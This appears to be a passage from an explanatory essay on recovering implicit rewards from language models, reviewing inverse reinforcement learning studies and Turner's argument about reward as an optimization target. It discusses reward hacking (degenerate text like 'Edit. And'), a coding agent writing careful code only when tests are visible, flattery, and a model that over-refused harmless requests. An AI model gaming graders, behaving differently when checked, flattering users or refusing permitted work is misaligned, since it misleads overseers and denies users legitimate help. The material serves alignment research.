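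If the difference arises because the model loses track of its situation, it should shrink when the context displays the current state, as it did when Yuan and Xie's puzzle models could see the board. It should also grow with the amount of information the agent has to track, and the agent should describe its situation incorrectly when asked. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) varied the number of facts that an agent had to track and how much they depended on one another. Success dropped sharply beyond a critical point, and the paper predicts that an agent's picture of the world will fail before its actions become invalid.

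*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested how tracking affects action, using pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked at the start. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B reasoning that conflicted with the history, its next command largely followed the reasoning. An error in a model's written account of the situation can therefore affect its actions even when the correct fact remains in the context.

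Some failures don't fit this explanation. Several models in the investment experiments stated the right goal but didn't act on it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found that five models sometimes kept issuing commands even when they had never received an intelligible goal. It distinguishes checking what a task requires from continuing the sequence of operations that the context suggests. An agent that continues the sequence may know its situation well, and showing it the current state would help less than interrupting that sequence.

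If an agent's objective refers to the past, its behavior should still differ between contexts after both remedies. Suppose an agent has promised a user not to rename a function, and a matched context has the same code and request but no promise. The tester adds the same note to both contexts, saying that the user would prefer to keep the name and how much trouble a change would cause them. If the promise mattered only as evidence of the user's wishes, it should no longer have an effect. An agent that values keeping its word should still be more reluctant to rename the function after promising not to, and should be less affected if a different agent made the promise. A developer might well want this kind of history dependence, but none of the experiments above isolates it.

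Even a difference that survives all these controls need not come from the reward, because the penalty for leaving π_ref can preserve differences that existed before training. Suppose an agent has one choice left, to edit or to ask, and the reference policy edits with probability 0.6 after one history and 0.3 after another. Training gives a reward of 1 for editing and 0 for asking, whatever the history. At β = 1, the optimal policy edits with probability 0.80 after the first history and 0.54 after the second. The odds of editing are still 3.5 times as high after the first history as after the second, the same ratio as before training.

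## What can a recovered reward say about a model's objective?

If an agent's objective referred to the past, researchers might hope to find it by working backwards from the agent's behaviour to a reward. There is always a reward to find. Take any model π that gives every token some probability, and let each token's reward be β log(π/π_ref). Then in every context

Σ π_ref(a|s) exp( r(s, a)/β ) = Σ π(a|s) = 1.

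Working backwards from the finished responses, we find that the soft value of each context is β times the logarithm of this sum. The sum is 1, so the soft value is 0. The formula for the best policy then gives back π, so the model is optimal for this reward, whatever it does.

A toy model that usually writes two different tokens and another that usually writes the same token twice are each optimal for their own implicit reward. Likewise, a model that wrongly gives 96 as the product of 5 and 16 is optimal for a reward that favours writing 96 there. On this account no model ever makes a mistake, because its implicit reward favours whatever errors it makes. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the reward behind an arbitrary language model may not be well behaved, then turn to training a model whose reward matches human preferences.

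Unless the reward is restricted in some way, no behaviour can count against the claim that a model optimises a reward. For example, suppose the reward must be a pass/fail score and the reference policy is uniform. An optimal model then has at most two different response probabilities, one for passing responses and one for failing responses. The toy model that writes b after a with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses evenly has three, since its probabilities are 0.45 for ab, 0.05 for aa, and 0.25 each for ba and bb. It is therefore not optimal for any pass/fail score at any β.

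### The choice of reference

Changing the reference policy can reverse what the implicit reward appears to favour. In this table, the toy model writes b after a with probability 0.9, β is 1, and only the reference policy changes.

| Reference probability of b after a | Implicit reward of b | Implicit reward of a second a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.97 | −0.07 | 1.20 |

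The same behaviour appears to come from a reward for different tokens, no reward, or a reward for matching tokens. The middle row compares the model with an exact copy of itself in this context. At the start of training, the two models match in every context, so all implicit rewards are zero, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

An implicit reward therefore describes the difference between two models. If a model already flattered users before reinforcement learning, and training did not change that habit, comparing the model before and after training gives flattery a reward of zero. Comparing the trained model with an earlier one that did not flatter users would give flattery a positive reward.

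Whether a recovered reward depends on history can be affected by the choice of reference policy. In the example of the agent that either edits a function or asks the user, training rewarded editing equally after both histories, but the agent edited more often after the first because the reference policy had done so. Measured against that reference policy, editing earns exactly 1 more than asking after either history. This recovered reward matches the training reward but does not reflect the history dependence in the agent's behaviour. Measured against a uniform reference, editing earns 1.41 more than asking after the first history and only 0.15 more after the second.

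### Tables, rules and goals

Even with a fixed reference, the implicit reward does not show how a model arrives at its choices. In the ten-token version of the toy example, each token that differs from the one before it earns 1 point. At β = 1 with a uniform reference, the best policy opens with either token and then switches with probability 0.731 at every step. Three quite different programs could behave this way:

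- a table with a stored probability for each of the 1,022 contexts that follow the opening token or a later one;
- a rule that writes the other token with probability 0.731;
- a planner that estimates how many points each choice will lead to and chooses accordingly.

The implicit reward is calculated only from probabilities, and all three programs produce the same probabilities. The table therefore gets the same reward as the planner, even though the planner might be said to have a goal and the table has none in any ordinary sense.

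A reward over full contexts can also depend on any condition visible in the text. For example, it could favour switching tokens if the prompt mentions Monday and repeating them otherwise. This is as valid a Markov reward as one that always favours switching, and if every test prompt mentions Monday, both fit the results perfectly. Similarly, a programming agent might write careful code only when its context contains tests. Assigning a reward to each context separately would reproduce this behaviour without showing that it depends on the tests.

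### What would make a recovered reward informative

A reward explains behaviour best when it is much simpler than the policy. In chess, "win the game" describes the goal briefly, while a list of good moves for every position would be enormous. In the ten-token example, the reward adds little to the explanation, because the policy "write the other token with probability 0.731" is about as short as the reward it follows from. The length of a description also depends on the language used to state it. A reward model with billions of parameters may predict behaviour well without being simple in any useful sense.

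A second advantage of a separate reward function is that it can predict the model's behaviour in new contexts. The implicit reward can't, because calculating β log(π/π_ref) in a context requires the model's probabilities there. A separate function fitted to some contexts can be tested on others, where its predictions could be wrong. But a second model trained to imitate the original might predict its responses equally well without any reward. A good test would compare the reward function with the imitator and include contexts where rival rewards lead to different choices.

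A recovered reward has its clearest advantage over imitation when the environment changes, because it can be optimised again under the new conditions, whereas an imitator has only learned the old behaviour. The resulting prediction is useful only if the data have ruled out rewards that explain behaviour equally well under the old conditions but lead to different behaviour under the new ones.

Suppose that a server may cut off the toy response after its first token, with probability p, and that a cut-off response receives no further reward. Compare the original last-token reward with its shaped version in which Φ(xa) = 5. Shaping adds 5 for opening with a and subtracts 5 at the next token. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the best policies open with a as follows:

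| Chance of a cut-off | Last-token reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 92% |
| 100% | 50% | 99% |

When the response may stop early, the 5 points always arrive but the later deduction may not. In general, for a shaped version of the last-token reward, the log-odds of opening with a are

p [ Φ(xa) − Φ(xb) ].

Behaviour before the change does not determine either potential, so it cannot show which column is right. Stopping with probability p has the same effect here as a discount factor of 1 − p.

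These predictions apply to a policy that has adapted to the cut-offs. A language model with fixed weights will keep opening with "a" half the time unless something in its context indicates the change. A tester could retrain the model on the new server or describe the cut-offs in the prompt. But the new prompt starts a separate prefix tree, and a reward specified context by context for the old tree can't be used to predict behavior in the new one. That requires a reward that covers both prompts, such as "1 point if the tokens differ".

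### Recovering rewards from trained models

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. Several groups have applied it to language models by training a model on a known reward, then trying to reconstruct that reward from responses the model wrote before and after training. This lets them compare the reconstruction with the original.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues made an early attempt to recover a reward in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted the recovered reward as a linear function of the original model's internal representation of a response. The fitting pushed the scores of non-toxic responses above those of toxic ones and counted a gap in the wrong direction double. On 500 test sentences, half of them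 toxic, the recovered reward classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

The recovered reward depended on the model's behaviour, since accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50% when the original training had gone badly. This result counts against the explanation that the internal representation contained enough information about toxicity to make classification easy, whatever the model had learned. However, the successful reconstructions classified toxicity slightly better than the reward used in training, so they were not simply copies of it.

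Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested reconstruction on a model with 7 billion parameters and five existing reward models. For each prompt, they collected one response from the trained model and four from the original model. They then taught a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. The toy example shows why this reveals the reward. The best policy writes ab with probability 0.366 and aa with probability 0.134, while the uniform reference gives each 0.25. If one of these responses came from each model, the chance that ab came from the trained one is

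0.366 / (0.366 + 0.134) = 0.73.

The log-odds are 1, the difference between the two original scores. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this method therefore learns the implicit reward of whole responses, up to a constant for each prompt. By the existence result, the network would have an implicit reward to learn even if the trained model pursued no objective. The useful evidence comes from comparing the network's scores with the known reward.

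The reconstructed rewards were fairly close to the originals, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89 for the five reward models (1 means identical rankings). *IR³* reports in its introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every case, which does not match these results. The reconstructed and original rewards favored different responses in roughly one in seven pairs.

### How much ambiguity remained

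Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight versions were similarly good at classification but gave quite different scores. Some gave large positive scores to non-toxic text, while others gave large negative scores to toxic text. The researchers interpret these as different human preferences and suggest that developers choose whichever suits their purpose.

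Part of that difference is only a constant, because scores of 5 for non-toxic text and −1 for toxic text have the same gap as scores of 1 and −5. The size of the gap affects training, but the fitting procedure provides little information about it. Once most pairs are in the right order, multiplying every score by 10 improves the fit further, unless a separate limit prevents it.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, tried to measure the ambiguity directly. They treated a whole response as one action and its reward as a weighted sum of fixed features taken from a language model. They started with a broad probability distribution over the weights, rather than a single set, and updated it using pairs of responses from before and after training. Five rounds of updates, each with new data, produced a much narrower distribution than one round. For a model with 1 billion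 parameters, a logarithmic measure of the distribution's volume fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. Accuracy at identifying which response came from the trained model hardly changed, going from 76% to 75%.

The paper treats the narrowing as evidence that the updates ruled out alternative rewards. This is doubtful because the method approximates the weights as independent. Suppose two features always have the same value. Comparisons can then reveal the sum of their weights but not the difference between them. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, the variance of the difference should stay at 2 however much data arrives. With enough data, however, the method can report a variance of 0.01 for each weight, and therefore only 0.02 for the difference. Features from a language model are often correlated, so the reported distribution may have narrowed much more than the evidence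 justified.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum also removes some ambiguity before any data are used, because such a reward cannot include an arbitrary constant for each prompt or move reward between tokens. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear function may be too restrictive for complex behaviour. On the harder task of recovering a reward for helpfulness, accuracy was about 73%, and a model with 8 billion parameters did barely better than one with 1 billion.

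The estimated uncertainty was still useful as a warning that a response was unlike those used to fit the reward. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, uncertainty about the reward separated the affected responses from normal ones much better than a toxicity score did (about 0.87 versus 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Uncertainty also rose almost exactly in line with a response's distance from the training data, but this is largely built in, since a weighted sum with uncertain weights becomes more uncertain as the features become more extreme.

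### Training a new model on the recovered reward

All three groups also used the recovered reward to retrain the original model. If the reconstruction is good, the new model should behave like the model they studied. In one comparison, Beigi and colleagues tried two methods that learn from the same responses without a separate reward model. The table shows the average score from the original reward model and how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to those of the studied model.

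| Training method | Original reward | GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitating the trained model's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Optimising the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO on before-and-after pairs | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| The trained model itself | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The recovered reward reproduced most of the change in behaviour, and did better than imitation. DPO came even closer, which fits the theory because DPO learns the same kind of implicit reward within the policy.

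Joselowitz and colleagues found that their smaller model gave toxic responses 12.4% of the time before training, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. The larger model provides a weaker test because training on the original reward reduced its toxicity only from 23.7% to 22.2%, leaving little change for the recovered reward to reproduce.

Bou and colleagues found that a reward can identify the trained model's responses well and still be a poor training signal. When they trained a model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text, with toxicity close to that from training on the original reward. Pairwise accuracy is measured only on responses that the earlier models wrote, but optimisation can find unusual responses that the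 recovered reward scores too highly.

Retraining is therefore a demanding test of whether the recovered reward ranks responses correctly, but retraining with the same transitions cannot distinguish between rewards in the same equivalence class. None of the three papers retrained the model with different transitions, as in the cut-off example, where equivalent rewards would have led to different behaviour.

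### The training reward and what the model pursues

Even a perfect reconstruction of the training reward would not determine how the model will act outside the training task. In the two-token example, rewarding different tokens gives the same scores as rewarding equal use of a and b, so a model trained on these scores might have learned either aim. On a four-token task, the response aabb would meet the second aim but not the first, because it uses a and b equally often but repeats each of them.

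The model's behaviour may also differ from the training reward because training stopped early or failed in some contexts. The toy model that writes b after a with probability 0.9 chooses evenly after b. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, its implicit reward is 2.2 higher for a different token than for a matching one after an opening a, and the same for both after an opening b. The training reward is 1 higher for a different token in both contexts. A perfect description of this model's behaviour would therefore be a poor reconstruction of its training reward. It also would not show whether the model chooses evenly after b because both tokens serve its objective equally well or because it has not learned what to do there.

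Beigi and colleagues say that their method does not need to recover the exact training reward, only an objective that explains how training changed the model's behaviour. Bou and colleagues make a stronger claim, presenting their method as a way to verify what language models are "truly trying to achieve". Their experiments show that a fitted reward can reproduce the effects of a known training reward on similar prompts. To show what a model is trying to achieve, they would also need evidence from situations where different possible aims lead to different actions.

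### Does the reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a policy but does not automatically become its goal. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza, for example, would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. To meet this definition, the agent does not need to represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it. A note added in 2023 limits the discussion to methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the environment.

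The score is not part of the context. During training it determines how strongly the optimiser reinforces each token, and after training the model writes ab without anyone calculating a score. Under GRPO, even the overall scale of the scores does not affect what the model learns.

This shows that a model does not have to value reward to behave well under it, but leaves open the possibility that a model could come to pursue reward. Language models learn from text that describes tests, graders and training methods, and a programming agent may read the tests that determine its score. Reinforcement could strengthen a general tendency to work out what the grader accepts and then produce it. The argument is also limited to methods like PPO. AlphaZero, which plays board games, searches possible future positions for moves that are likely to win, so winning plays a direct part in how it chooses.

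Examples of reward hacking do not establish that a model is a reward optimizer. The model that wrote "Edit. And" received high scores for poor text, but it could have learned to produce fragments without learning to seek high scores in general. Turner's definition suggests a more direct test. In the toy example, the prompt could contain a user's request for two different tokens and a note that the checker now gives 1 point for matching tokens. A model would qualify as a reward optimizer if it reliably wrote aa or bb in many such situations. If it kept writing ab or ba, it would not qualify, although "the tokens should differ" might still describe its behaviour very well.

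Describing a model with a reward function is therefore compatible with Turner's position. A function of the text can predict which responses a model prefers, even if receiving scores is not the model's objective. The disagreement is about whether that function is also the model's objective, which the three reconstruction experiments do not test.

### Conclusions that survive the ambiguity

The classification by Skalse and colleagues offers a way to use a recovered reward without identifying the single correct one. A conclusion is safe if it holds for every reward that fits the data. For an optimal policy with a known β and reference policy, this makes it safe to draw conclusions about differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but not about the rewards of single tokens or comparisons across prompts.

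An assumption can sometimes narrow the disagreement enough to be useful. In the cut-off example, suppose there is good reason to believe that the potentials of xa and xb both lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With a 50% chance of a cut-off, the log-odds of opening with a also lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the best policy opens with a between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time. If the assumed limits are right, this prediction is reliable even though the reward remains unknown. With no limit on the potentials, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is possible.

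Explanations based on the internal features of a recovered reward model need more caution. Beigi and colleagues split their reconstructed reward into contributions from many features, then used known examples of reward hacking to find which features were responsible. For a model that refused too many requests, they found 19 such features, including standard refusal phrases and excessive hedging. A different network could calculate the same reward from different features, so behaviour alone does not show that this explanation is the right one.

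The features were still useful for changing the model. When the researchers retrained it with a penalty on the suspect features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method needed 100 to 500 labelled examples of the problem, so someone had to recognise the unwanted behaviour before looking for its source in the reward.
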